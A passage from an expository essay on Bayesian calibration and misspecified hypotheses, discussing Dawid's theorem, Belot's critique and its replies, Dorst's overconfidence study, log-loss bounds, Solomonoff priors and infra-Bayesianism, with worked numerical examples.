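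Dawid thought it irrational to be certain of one's own calibration, since real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and he wrote that the theorem had shaken his confidence that coherence is always the right standard. He proposed that forecasters treat their credences like a statistical program, using them while they seem to work and modifying or replacing them when they fail. (The statistician George Box had made a similar proposal about checking models.) Dawid admitted that this procedure is incoherent and is not guaranteed to do better than a coherent one.

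In a comment printed with Dawid's article, Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but did not find it alarming. No human could have the prior that the theorem assumes, because they would have to anticipate every possible observation and every future meteorological theory, and decide in advance how to respond to each. Someone who had done this would already have decided what to believe after a run of bad forecasts, and Kadane asks why they should change anything when the run occurs. He adds that no finite sequence of results limits what happens in the long run, so the forecaster never observes the long-run miscalibration that they were certain would not happen.

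Kadane's point about human limits is a good reason for people to recalibrate, since a person's 30 percent rarely reflects everything they know. The point does not apply to an ideal agent, whose credences by definition reflect all its information. His question about why such an agent should change anything is hard to answer. If its credences were right given its prior, only the prior could be at fault, and conditionalisation never revises the prior.

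### Rain that follows rain

A forecaster can also be wrong in a way its calibration record does not reveal. Dawid describes a forecaster who is certain that each day has the same unknown chance of rain, independently of the other days. If its prior over that chance is uniform, its forecast after r wet days in n is given by Laplace's formula, (r + 1)/(n + 2).

Suppose that the weather actually comes in spells. It rains on 80 percent of the days that follow a wet day and on 20 percent of those that follow a dry day. In the long run half of all days are wet, so the forecaster soon says about 50 percent every day. Over 1,000 typical days, the results look like this:

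| Day before | Days | Forecast | Wet days | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 500 | 50% | 400 | 80% |
| Dry | 500 | 50% | 100 | 20% |
| All days | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 50% |

The forecaster is calibrated overall because its forecasts of 50 percent come true half the time, so recalibration would not help it. But its forecasts are off by 30 points after every wet day, and by 30 points in the other direction after every dry one. The days that follow a wet day are a set we can choose in advance, so the forecaster was certain that its forecasts would match the frequency on those days too.

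More data will not help either. The forecast depends only on the number of wet days, not on their order.

An agent whose prior gives some probability to spells will do much better. Suppose it starts with a credence of one in a million that the weather comes in spells of this kind, and gives the rest to the hypothesis that each day is an independent toss of a fair coin. Each day that repeats the previous day's weather multiplies the odds in favour of spells by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each change multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. After 80 repeats and 20 changes, the odds have grown by a factor of about 235 million, to about 235 to 1 in favour of spells. The agent then forecasts a nearly 80 percent chance of rain after a rainy day.

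This agent corrected a bad pattern in its forecasts without recalibrating. It raised its credence in a hypothesis it had thought very unlikely, which changed its forecasts.

### Correcting hunches and instruments

An ideal agent can also correct anything it uses as evidence, including its own hunches. Dawid notes that a forecaster's information may include the output of a computer forecasting system, and that adjusting this output poses no dilemma when the system turns out to be miscalibrated. An agent can treat a gut feeling the same way, as a reading from an instrument of unknown reliability.

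Suppose that on some mornings the agent has a hunch that the chance of rain is 30 percent. At first it trusts the hunch about as much as it would if it had already seen 100 such mornings, 30 of them followed by rain. It then keeps a record:

- Before any records, its credence in rain on a morning with this hunch is 30/100 = 30 percent.
- After 100 such mornings, 20 of them followed by rain, its credence is (30 + 20)/(100 + 100) = 25 percent.
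- After 1,000 such mornings, 200 of them followed by rain, it is (30 + 200)/(100 + 1,000) = 20.9 percent.

The agent still has the hunch of 30 percent but has learned to treat it as about 21 percent, which looks like recalibration to an outside observer.

The agent cannot apply the same correction to its final credence. After the first 100 mornings, that credence is 25 percent, which already takes those mornings into account. Lowering it because the hunch has been too high would count them twice, giving (50 + 20)/(200 + 100), or 23.3 percent.

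Counting twice brings the agent closer to the truth if the true frequency is 20 percent, but takes it further away if the true frequency is 30 percent and the first 100 mornings were unusually dry. The agent's initial trust in the hunch already reflected how likely it thought each case was, so it expects to do worse by counting twice.

So "I tend to be overconfident" can be a useful discovery for an ideal agent only if "I" refers to something other than its final credences. (Whether an agent could have evidence that its own reasoning is faulty is a separate question.)

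### Weather that defeats any forecaster

Dawid thought it doubtful, though not impossible, that some prior would be calibrated whatever happened. In *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985), Oakes gave a one-page proof that no prior is. For any prior, the chance of rain each day could depend on that prior's forecast in such a way that the two are never equal. For example, the chance might be 50 points above any forecast of up to 50 percent, and 50 points below any higher forecast. It would then rain on 80 percent of the days with a forecast of 30 percent, so the prior would not be calibrated.

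Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* describes an even simpler adversary, who makes it snow whenever the forecast is below 50 percent and keeps it dry otherwise. The forecaster that uses Laplace's formula starts with a forecast of 1/2, so it doesn't snow. The next forecast is 1/3, so it snows. Then the forecast is 2/4 and it doesn't snow, then 2/5 and it does. It snows every second day, forever, and the forecaster says exactly 50 percent before every dry day and slightly less before every snowy one.

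Real weather does not respond to forecasts, but it could still happen to snow every second day. A better forecaster would notice that pattern and predict it, but some other sequence defeats that forecaster too.

Belot notes that a forecaster who chooses forecasts at random can win some variants of the game, citing a 1998 paper by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra, but that randomising makes no difference if the adversary sees the announced figure before choosing the weather. Randomising can help when the adversary has to fix the weather before the random draw. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each day to decide whether to announce a 49 or 51 percent chance of snow. An adversary who cannot see the toss cannot make it snow only on the 49 percent days. If it snows on half of all days, it will snow on about half of the days in each group, so both figures will be nearly right. If the adversary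 makes it snow more often, the forecaster can raise both figures.

Randomising can protect the calibration of the forecasts an agent announces, but it doesn't give an ideal agent a way to correct its credences. The coin toss is no evidence about snow, so the agent's credence in snow stays the same whichever way the coin lands, and only the forecast it announces changes.

### Is it arrogant to be certain of success?

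Dawid's theorem is one of a family of results showing that an ideal agent is certain it will eventually get things right. Philosophers often cite these results in defence of Bayesian reasoning, but in *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot (2013) argues that they count against it.

In Belot's main example, an agent sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the sequence is periodic, meaning it repeats a single block forever. The agent succeeds if its credence that the sequence is periodic eventually stays on the correct side of one half. Belot calls an agent open-minded if, whatever it has seen, some further digits would bring this credence to one half or more and others would bring it below one half.

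Suppose that the agent gives half its credence to the digits being tosses of a fair coin. It divides the other half among the periodic sequences, with nine tenths of that half for the first one on some list, nine tenths of the remainder for the second, and so on. We can make this agent change its mind as often as we like:

- To raise its credence that the sequence is periodic, we keep showing digits from one periodic sequence that fits everything so far. Each digit halves the weight of the coin hypothesis and leaves the weight of that periodic sequence unchanged.
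- To lower its credence, we choose each digit to rule out the most probable periodic sequence that remains. This removes at least nine tenths of the weight of the periodic sequences, while the weight of the coin hypothesis only halves.

If we alternate between these forever, the agent never settles on an answer. Belot shows that we can do the same to any open-minded agent. An agent that isn't open-minded will sometimes settle on an answer that no later digit can change, and for some sequences that answer is wrong. So every prior fails on infinitely many sequences, but gives probability zero to the set of sequences on which it fails.

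Belot objects that an ideal agent is not allowed to think it might fail. He does not blame the agent for failing, because every other method of answering the question fails in the same way. He contrasts the ideal agent with one that has to work out from a coin's tosses whether the coin is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses carry no information about this, and the second agent can admit it may never find out.

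Belot thinks it is implausible that open-mindedness is the problem and that a rational agent should be willing to settle the question at some point. If the digits recorded the tumbling of Saturn's moon Hyperion, for example, one might reasonably think that its motion is probably chaotic but possibly periodic with a very long and complicated period. It is hard to see why rationality should require that a finite set of observations could settle the matter for good.

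Belot also argues that the failures are typical in a topological sense, which can be defined by a game. Two players take turns adding a block of digits, of any finite length, to a sequence. A property is typical if the second player can guarantee that the finished sequence has it, however the first player plays. On each turn, the second player can add enough digits to make an open-minded agent change its mind twice, so it is typical for the agent never to settle. Poor calibration is also typical.

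Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues reply in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* that this standard defeats itself. The second player could also add 1s on one turn until they make up 99 percent of the sequence, then add 0s on the next turn until the 1s make up 1 percent, and so on with ever more extreme targets. So in a typical sequence the frequency of 1s swings between nearly 0 and nearly 100 percent forever. An agent that gave a credence of 1 to whatever is typical would have to be certain of these swings, and no evidence could change its mind. Even someone with the ordinary belief that a fair coin will land heads about half the time in the long run gives a credence of 1 to something atypical.

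This is a good reason not to use topology as a guide to credences. But it does not answer Belot's simpler complaint that the agent knows it would fail on infinitely many sequences, yet cannot give any positive credence to facing one of them.

Cisewski and colleagues propose a different test of modesty: whether shared evidence would bring agents with different opinions into agreement. They rely on a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which shows that if two agents agree about which events have probability zero, each is certain that the largest difference between their credences will shrink to zero as they see the same evidence. However, agents can agree and all be wrong. Two forecasters who are both certain that the weather on different days is independent would come to agree on a forecast of about 50 percent, even though it rains 80 percent of the time after a wet day. The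 test would reveal their error only if someone in the group thought that one day's weather might depend on the previous day's.

### Attempts to make room for doubt

Elga (2016), in *Bayesian humility*, replies that Belot's argument works only if credences are countably additive. This means that if an event can happen in infinitely many mutually exclusive ways, the agent's credence in the event is the sum of its credences in those ways. Some Bayesians reject countable additivity as a requirement of rationality, and Elga points out that they can allow any degree of humility.

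His example, as Cisewski and colleagues reconstruct it, involves a coin whose chance of heads changes at some point. The chance either rises from 10 to 90 percent or falls from 90 to 10 percent, and the agent has a credence of one half in each possibility. The agent is certain that the change will happen, but for each toss, it has zero credence that the change will happen then. A countably additive agent could not have these credences, because infinitely many zeros add up to zero rather than one.

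This agent is certain that the change is still to come, however many tosses it sees. If 90 percent of the tosses so far are heads, it becomes almost certain that the long-run frequency will be 10 percent. But if the long-run frequency is 90 percent, the agent will eventually see about 90 percent heads and become more and more certain that the long-run frequency is 10 percent. The same happens in reverse if the long-run frequency is 10 percent. So at the start the agent is certain that its credences will converge on the wrong answer.

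Cisewski and colleagues doubt that this is humility. At every stage the agent is certain that the change is still ahead, so it is confident that its current answer is right.

*Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2021) develops this objection. It calls a sequence deceptive if it leads the agent towards certainty in something false. An agent approaching certainty cannot tell whether the sequence is deceptive, so it will make the same decisions whether its initial credence in being deceived was 0, 10 or 90 percent. Gong and colleagues conclude that such a credence is not modest in the ordinary sense, since it never affects what the agent does.

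Gong and colleagues apply this to Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart's 2019 proposal to give positive credence to every set of failures that is typical in the topological sense. One way to do this is to mix an ordinary prior with one that is not countably additive. They prove that an agent with such a mixed prior can give positive credence to being deceived about a hypothesis and still have no way to notice the deception. Another way to carry out the proposal makes the agent certain from the start that the frequencies will swing forever between 0 and 100 percent.

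Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, accepts Belot's argument but thinks it is a problem only for agents with precise credences. He first shows that modesty is not odd in finite cases. Suppose an agent will see only the first of three binary digits and thinks all eight possible sequences are equally likely. After seeing the first digit, it will think that digit is probably in the majority. Its credence that this judgment will be correct is only three quarters, which is coherent.

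Weatherson then replaces the single set of credences with a collection of probability functions, and compares the agent to a parliament whose views differ from those of its members. The agent succeeds only if there is some moment after which every function in the collection is on the correct side of one half. Suppose the digits are all 0s. Each function might eventually become confident that the sequence is periodic, but some take longer than others, and there may be no moment by which all of them have. The agent can then fail even though each of its functions succeeds. So the agent need not be certain of success just because each function is certain of its own.

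In this example the agent's modesty has a serious drawback, because no finite number of 0s will make it confident that the sequence is periodic. Weatherson recognises this, and also requires that some possible evidence could make an agent confident. His reply also departs somewhat from the original question, because an agent with a collection of probability functions is not the ideal agent of standard decision theory, which has one credence for each proposition.

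### Rational people can be expected to be miscalibrated

Psychologists often use calibration to test whether people are rational. If people are right about only 60 percent of the things they are 80 percent confident in, many researchers conclude that they are irrationally overconfident. Dorst (2023) argues in *Being Rational and Being Wrong* that this conclusion often doesn't follow.

Dorst ran a test of this kind with 200 people in the United States. Each person saw 20 random pairs of large American cities, guessed which city in each pair had more people, and rated their confidence in each guess from 50 to 100 percent. Dorst counted a question as hard if fewer than 75 percent of its answers were correct.

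| Questions | Average confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 75.1% | 45.2% |
| Easy | 84.7% | 92.1% |
| All | 79.8% | 68.0% |

On the hard questions, people were 75 percent confident but only 45 percent correct, which looks like severe overconfidence. On the easy questions, they were underconfident. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect, and many have taken it as evidence of irrationality.

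But a question counts as hard here because many people got it wrong, and Dawid's theorem does not apply to questions sorted this way after the fact. Even a perfect forecaster would look overconfident on the questions it got wrong and underconfident on the ones it got right.

Dorst measured this effect by simulating a forecaster who knows the exact bias of every coin in a large collection and predicts how each will land. Over all the trials, it is perfectly calibrated. But its average confidence is 72.7 percent in trials where 60 percent of its predictions come true, and 77 percent in trials where 90 percent do. Its confidence rises slightly in the better trials because those tend to include more heavily biased coins, but it can't predict luck, so its confidence changes much less than its accuracy.

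Sorting explains only part of Dorst's results. His participants' confidence was less closely related to their accuracy than the perfect forecaster's would be, and there was also a 12-point gap across the full, unsorted set of questions. Luck on separate questions can hardly explain such poor results either. The success rate on the hard questions was 45.2 percent, and in 8 million simulations of a forecaster with some random noise in its confidence, only 183 had a rate of 51.5 percent or lower.

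Dorst suggests that the errors were not independent, because evidence about a subject can be misleading on many questions at once. In one of his examples, someone draws a single coin from an urn of 60 double-headed and 40 double-tailed coins and tosses it ten times. If you forecast all ten tosses in advance, you should be 60 percent confident in heads for each. But you know the coin will land heads either every time or never, so you are certain to be miscalibrated. If you saw each result before forecasting the next, you would be 60 percent confident in heads for the first toss and certain of the other nine results.

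A simulation in which the evidence is misleading to varying degrees, with some noise in people's confidence, fits the results well, but Dorst thought of applying this version only after seeing the data, and he warns readers to be cautious about it. The results therefore show that rational people could have produced scores much like these, but not that his participants were rational.

Dorst still thinks calibration scores are useful, because people can use them to see how wrong their past judgements were and so do better. He imagines a student, Georgie, whose teacher gave her an outdated geography textbook. Many of her answers are wrong, although it was reasonable to trust the book. When she sees her score, she can start to trust the book less, just as the agent with the hunch learned to read 30 percent as 21 percent.

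## When the truth is missing from the agent's hypotheses

A forecaster certain that each day's weather is independent of the last could never discover that rain comes in spells. Another forecaster initially gave spells a credence of one in a million, which was enough for it to discover them in about 100 days. Learning theorists say that realisability holds when the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses and has positive credence, as it did for the second forecaster. Realisability limits how much an ideal agent can lose by starting with the wrong beliefs. Without it, the agent can become ever more confident of something false, and more evidence may not help.

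### The cost of a low prior

Log loss measures how badly a forecast did. If an agent gave probability p to what then happened, its log loss is ln(1/p). This is 0 if the agent was certain of the outcome, 0.69 if it gave it a 50 percent chance, and 4.6 if it gave it 1 percent. The probabilities of successive events multiply, so their losses add, and the total loss depends only on the probability the agent gave the whole sequence at the start.

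Suppose that the true hypothesis has a prior of w = 0.001.

1. The agent's probability for a sequence is the average of the probabilities under its various hypotheses, weighted by its credences in them.
2. The true hypothesis contributes 0.001 times the sequence's true probability to this average, and no other hypothesis contributes less than zero.
3. So the agent's probability for the sequence is at least one thousandth of the true one.
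4. Taking logarithms, the agent's total loss exceeds that of someone who knew the truth from the start by at most ln(1,000), or about 6.9.

In general the limit is ln(1/w), however many observations the agent makes. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* derives a limit on the errors in the agent's forecasts. For observations with two possible outcomes, the squared gaps between the forecasts and the true chances have an expected total of at most half of ln(1/w), or 3.45 in this case. A gap of 10 percentage points adds 0.01 to the total, so on average the agent will make at most 345 errors that large, however long it goes on. According to *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007), the observations don't have to be independent, and the environment can change.

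The first half of this argument still works if the hypothesis is false. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare hypotheses to experts and credences to the agent's trust in them. The agent's total loss exceeds the best expert's by at most ln(1/w), where w is the agent's initial trust in that expert. But if all the experts predict badly, an agent that does nearly as well as the best of them may still predict badly.

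### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

An agent watching a fair coin might consider only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.3 and that it is 0.6. It starts with a credence of one half in each. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 0.6/0.3 = 2, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.7 = 4/7, so a head and a tail together multiply them by 8/7. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the odds are about 790 to 1 in favour of 0.6. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, they are about 10²⁹ to 1.

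Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved more generally that, under certain conditions, an agent's credence ends up concentrated on a particular set of hypotheses even if none of the agent's hypotheses is true. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2025), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, restate the result for a finite list of hypotheses, where credence concentrates on those with the lowest average log loss. For the fair coin, 0.6 loses on average 0.020 more per toss than the truth does, and 0.3 loses 0.087 more. This average extra loss is called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The difference between the two figures adds up over the tosses, and the odds of 0.6 against 0.3 grow exponentially with the total.

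The nearest hypothesis in this sense may not be the one whose probability is closest to the true one. Suppose an event happens on 1 percent of days, and an agent considers only the hypotheses that it never happens and that it happens half the time. "Never" is off by only one percentage point, but the first occurrence refutes it, and the agent then forecasts 50 percent forever.

This can also lead to bad choices. If the event costs the agent 100 and protection costs 10 a day, the agent will buy protection every day. Someone sure that the event never happens would lose only 1 a day on average. In *Which misspecifications persist?*, Fudenberg and Lanzani study this kind of problem with an evolutionary model in which each generation learns from the previous generation's data. They find that a population can keep a wrong model because agents who switch to a better-fitting one choose worse actions.

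A missing truth is sometimes harmless. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, show that credence gathers near the closest hypothesis in much richer models too. In one of their examples, an agent estimates a curve from noisy measurements and wrongly assumes that the noise is normally distributed, but under their conditions it still finds the right curve. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, gives conditions under which credences converge even when every hypothesis is wrong and each observation may depend on earlier ones.

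### Why the agent does not notice

After 1,000 tosses, the agent is practically certain that the chance of heads is 0.6, even though it has seen heads only half the time. If the chance were 0.6, the probability of 500 heads or fewer would be about one in 10 billion.

It doesn't, because conditionalisation only compares hypotheses with one another. The results are very improbable if the chance is 0.6, but far more improbable if it is 0.3. To conclude that it was wrong, the agent would have to raise its credence in a hypothesis under which about half of the tosses land heads, and it has no such hypothesis.

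Suppose someone keeps offering the agent tickets that cost 55 cents and pay a dollar if the next toss lands heads. The agent expects to gain 5 cents on each ticket but loses 5 cents on average. After 1,000 tosses it has lost about 50 dollars, and it is even keener to buy the next ticket than it was at the start. So an ideal agent can keep making the same costly mistake without learning from it. It reasons correctly and can see its losses, but it has no hypothesis that would explain them.

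### When credences never settle

Two wrong hypotheses can also be equally near the truth, and Berk gave an example of this in which the agent's credences never converge. *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection* (2025) describes a version in which a coin is fair and one hypothesis is that the chance of heads is 0.45. The equally distant alternative is 0.55. As with Ortega's coin learner, the odds depend only on the surplus of heads over tails, and here each extra head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.55 by 11/9.

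That surplus wanders at random. After 10,000 tosses it is typically about 100 in one direction or the other, which gives odds of roughly 500 million to 1 in favor of one hypothesis. At that point, there is about an 82 percent chance that the agent is more than 99 percent sure of one of the hypotheses. But the surplus returns to zero infinitely often, so the agent will keep changing its mind.

Autzen (2017), in *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, considers a more open-minded agent. It splits its credence equally between the coin being biased towards heads and biased towards tails, and treats all degrees of bias as equally likely. In the long run it correctly forecasts about 50 percent for every toss, because it allows for arbitrarily small biases. But its credence in a bias towards heads can end up anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, so it has a 20 percent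 chance of being more than 90 percent confident in one of the two false answers. Autzen notes that the agent can recognise the problem if it also looks at its credences about the exact chance of heads, which cluster around one half.

Forecasts can keep swinging too. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives the example of a sequence with 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, each run twice as long as the last. After the first 15 tosses, a forecaster using Laplace's formula gives heads a probability of about 35 percent, just before 16 heads in a row. After that run, the forecast for heads is 67 percent, just before 32 tails. The forecast is most wrong at the start of each run and takes longer to recover each time.

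### Certainties that conditionalisation cannot undo

An agent that has ruled out a hypothesis has a credence of 1 that it is false, and conditionalisation never lowers a credence of 1. If the agent is certain of a proposition H, then "H and E" is as probable as E, so its credence in H given E is also 1.

Giving zero credence to a truth is a problem for evidence as well as for hypotheses. An ideal agent makes no mistakes in reasoning, but its eyes or instruments can mislead it. Suppose it looks at its barometer in bad light and conditionalises on "the barometer has fallen" when the barometer is actually steady. The agent is now certain that the barometer has fallen, and its credence in rain is 0.95. If it looks again in daylight and sees that the barometer is steady, it learns something to which it gave zero credence, and conditionalising on that would require it to divide zero by zero.

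A coherent agent can easily get into this position. In his comment on Dawid's article, Joseph Kadane imagines someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. These beliefs are coherent, but Kadane expects that this person will soon see something happen to which they gave zero probability.

As a precaution, the agent can conditionalise on something more modest, such as "the barometer looks as if it has fallen". Suppose a glance in bad light gives the right impression 90 percent of the time, whether or not the barometer has fallen. After a glance that suggests a fall, the agent's credence in a fall rises from 0.0625 to 0.375, and its credence in rain is 0.375 × 0.95 + 0.625 × 0.15 = 0.45. If the glance was misleading, a clear look in daylight can still correct these credences. But the agent must have considered the possibility of a misleading glance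 in advance, so the precaution helps only with mistakes that its hypotheses already allow for.

Jeffrey's rule handles experiences that change a credence without making anything certain. Suppose a glance leaves the agent 80 percent confident that the barometer has fallen, and it can't describe what it saw more exactly. The agent keeps its conditional credences in rain, 0.95 given a fall and 0.15 given no fall, and averages them using its new credences as weights, which gives 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.79. If a second look lowers its confidence in a fall to 1 percent, its credence in rain drops to about 0.16. The rule lets the agent learn from a doubtful observation without treating it as certain, but it can't remove an existing certainty. If a statement already has a credence of 1, its credence is 1 both given a fall and given no fall, so the weighted average is still 1.

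An agent could also withdraw a certainty, return to the credences it would have had without it, and update again on its other evidence. But it has to know which certainty to withdraw. Suppose the agent is certain that the barometer fell and that it falls only when the air pressure does, and then it learns that the pressure has not changed. At least one of these three beliefs must be false. The agent has credence 1 in all of them, so to choose between them it needs a separate ranking of how readily it would give up each one.

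On a more relaxed view, being certain of a statement means relying on it completely now, which is compatible with having a plan for giving it up later. However, an ideal agent that is certain the barometer fell would not pay even a cent to look again, because it is certain of what it would see. It can use its plan only if it comes across contrary evidence for free.

Cromwell's rule, as the statistician Dennis Lindley called it, is to avoid certainty by giving positive credence to everything that is possible. Dawid points out that no agent can follow this rule when the possibilities form a continuum, such as the exact points at which a dart can land. At most ten mutually exclusive possibilities can each have a credence of at least one tenth, at most a hundred can each have at least one hundredth, and so on. All the possibilities with positive credence can therefore go on a single list, and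 even an infinite list leaves out some points on the dartboard. Dawid prefers a weaker rule that allows zero credence only in what one can safely ignore. But by his calibration theorem, a coherent forecaster gives zero credence to being miscalibrated in the long run, which a forecaster can't safely ignore.

### Testing the model from outside

Many statisticians deal with missing hypotheses by testing their models and replacing those that fail, as Dawid and George Box proposed. Gelman and Shalizi's *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) recommends posterior predictive checks, which compare data simulated from the fitted model with the real data.

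The forecaster who thinks that each day's weather is independent of the last could run such a check after 1,000 days:

- Draw a chance of rain from its current credences, which will be close to 50 percent.
- Simulate 1,000 independent days with that chance.
- Count the days that have the same weather as the day before.
- Repeat this many times and compare the counts with the real one.

Nearly all the simulated counts will be between 450 and 550. The real count is about 800, because the weather comes in spells, so the check exposes the false assumption. But whether a check finds an error depends on what one counts. If the forecaster had counted wet days instead, both the simulations and the real weather would have given about 500, and the model would have passed.

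Gelman and Shalizi think it is harmful to treat Bayesian statistics as only a way of calculating the probabilities of hypotheses, because this leads people to compare models without checking any of them. They recommend building large models, checking them with graphs, and expanding them when they fail. Autzen quotes them as saying that they have never seen a researcher identify in advance a model that captures every systematic influence.

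Dawid found the general message of such testing incoherent but unavoidable, and he saw no clear principles for carrying out the testing in detail. With enough tests, one will fail by chance, so he suggested choosing the test in advance. In *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), a sympathetic commentator notes that Gelman admits this approach to Bayesian philosophy is underdeveloped.

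The charge of incoherence is correct but may not matter much in practice. Suppose that after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the agent with the two wrong hypotheses replaces them and starts forecasting a 50 percent chance of heads. Like a forecaster that recalibrates, it could lose 10 cents on a dollar ticket through a pair of bets. If it had stayed coherent, it could have lost an average of up to 10 cents on each later toss.

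A more serious problem is that an ideal agent would have no reason to replace its hypotheses. The agent is certain that one of them is true, so it would regard a failed check as an extraordinary coincidence. A statistician can act on a failed check because they don't fully believe the model.

### Including more hypotheses

An agent could start with a much wider prior, so that the truth is less likely to be missing. The log-loss bound shows that even a small credence in the truth can keep the agent's extra loss low. If the agent with the two wrong hypotheses had also given a credence of 0.01 to the coin being fair, its total loss would never have been more than 4.6 above that of someone who knew the truth. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the odds in favour of a fair coin would have been about 15 million to 1.

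Ray Solomonoff proposed the widest prior in common use, which includes every environment that a computer program can generate. Each extra bit in a program's length halves its credence. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that the usual bounds then hold for any computable environment. If a 100-bit program determines everything that happens, the total credence that the agent ever gives to wrong predictions is at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent doesn't have to believe that the world is computable. In any world, its total loss is nearly as low as that of any computable predictor.

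But no prior can include every hypothesis, as we can show with the same bound. Suppose any agent forecasts coin tosses and the coin always goes against its forecast, as the snow did in Belot's example. The agent loses at least ln 2, or about 0.69, on every toss, while a hypothesis that predicts exactly this sequence loses nothing. If that hypothesis had a prior of 0.001, the agent's total loss could never exceed about 6.91, but after ten tosses it is at least 6.93. The agent's loss would eventually exceed the limit for any positive prior, so the hypothesis must have had a prior of zero.

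If a program can calculate the agent's forecasts, a slightly longer program can generate the sequence that defeats the agent. So an agent whose hypotheses include every computable sequence can't itself be computable, and neither is Solomonoff's prior. An ideal agent can still have such hypotheses, because it can calculate without limit. But its hypotheses can't describe its own forecasts, which is a problem if the environment responds to them.

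Agents with wide priors also need more data to learn. Freedman warned in 1999 that the data outweigh the prior only when there are many observations for each unknown quantity. Suppose a forecaster allows the chance of rain to depend on which of the last ten days were wet. There are 1,024 possible patterns, so after 1,000 days it has seen each pattern about once on average, and most of its forecasts still depend heavily on its prior. A wide prior also guarantees less about an agent's actions than about its predictions. Demski and Garrabrant note that the known results on how well an agent with Solomonoff's prior will act still assume realisability.

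### Hypotheses that arrive late

People often think of a hypothesis only after they have seen the evidence for it. Conditionalisation has no step for this, because it only redistributes credence among hypotheses that the agent already has. An agent that acquires new hypotheses needs another rule.

A natural rule is to make room for the new hypothesis by shrinking all the old credences in the same proportion. Suppose that after 50 heads in 100 tosses, the agent considers for the first time that the coin might be fair. Its credences in 0.6 and 0.3 both shrink, but the odds between them stay at 790 to 1.

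The rule does not determine how large that share should be. The agent could ask what credence it would have given to a fair coin at the start, and then update on all the tosses. If its answer is 0.01, its credence in a fair coin should now be about 13 percent. But knowing how the tosses landed can distort its answer. It might also think of the hypothesis that the coin was bound to produce exactly these 100 results in this order. That hypothesis gives the sequence a probability of 1, while a fair coin gives it a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. If the agent decided that this hypothesis too would have deserved a credence of 0.01, it would become almost certain of it.

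Reserving some credence for "something I haven't thought of" doesn't solve the problem either. Demski and Garrabrant note that Bayesian updating requires each hypothesis to assign definite probabilities to observations. "Something I haven't thought of" assigns none, so the agent can't calculate whether 500 heads should make that hypothesis more or less probable.

### Reacting less to each observation

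Bervoets and colleagues instead suggest that the agent keep its wrong hypotheses but react less to the evidence. Their agent works out the credences it would get by conditionalising, then moves only a fraction of the way towards them, and this fraction shrinks as it observes more. They prove that if the fraction shrinks neither too fast nor too slowly, the agent's forecasts converge to the best mixture of its hypotheses. For the fair coin, this mixture gives a credence of 1/3 to 0.3 and 2/3 to 0.6, which produces the correct forecast of 0.5.

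An agent that is already nearly certain of 0.6 shows why smaller steps help. If it conditionalises, each head halves its credence in 0.3 and each tail multiplies that credence by 1.75. A head and a tail together multiply it by 0.875, so it shrinks toward zero. If the agent moves only a tenth of the way to the conditionalised credence each time, the factors are 0.95 and 1.075, which multiply to about 1.02. The credence in 0.3 then slowly recovers until the two hypotheses balance.

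This agent predicts the coin perfectly but doesn't know that it is fair, because that isn't one of its hypotheses. Bervoets and colleagues suggest treating credences that don't settle on a single hypothesis as a warning that probably none of the hypotheses is true.

Reacting less to evidence can also make the agent's beliefs less accurate. Bervoets and colleagues give an example in which a signal appears two thirds of the time, but the agent believes that it appears 90 percent of the time in one state of the world and 10 percent in the other. Conditionalisation leads the agent to the right state despite these wrong figures, while the cautious rule leaves it with a credence of only 17/24, or about 71 percent, in that state. Because the cautious rule departs from conditionalisation, the agent is also open to the same kind of losing bets as a forecaster that recalibrates.

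### Sets of probabilities

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research on AI, represents a hypothesis as a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent judges each act by its lowest expected payoff under any distribution in the set. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains the idea with a bettor named Bob and a skilled predictor named Omega. Omega asks Bob one of two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no. Bob can refuse to bet, or he can answer and win $1.10 if right or lose $1 if wrong.

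Bob, an ordinary Bayesian, expects to gain at least 5 cents by betting. But Omega can predict Bob's answer to each question, and picks one he will get wrong if there is one. The probability that Bob would get both questions right is only one quarter, so he loses 47.5 cents per round on average. To predict this loss, he would have to believe that an answer is more likely to be wrong because he is going to give it, which the post describes as an odd view of cause and effect.

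Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian, has a set of distributions that covers many ways Omega might choose. Whatever answers she plans to give, betting loses on average under some distribution in the set, so she refuses to bet and loses nothing.

The same caution would protect an agent betting on the coin. If it considers every chance of heads from 0.3 to 0.6, it won't pay 55 cents for a ticket on heads, because the ticket might be worth only 30. But it also won't pay 40 cents, although the ticket is worth 50. It turns down good bets as well as bad ones until it learns enough to narrow its set. Preparing for the worst case in a set doesn't protect the agent from an environment outside it, so the set still needs to include the truth in some form, though the agent no longer needs a precise description of it.

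### An agent inside its environment

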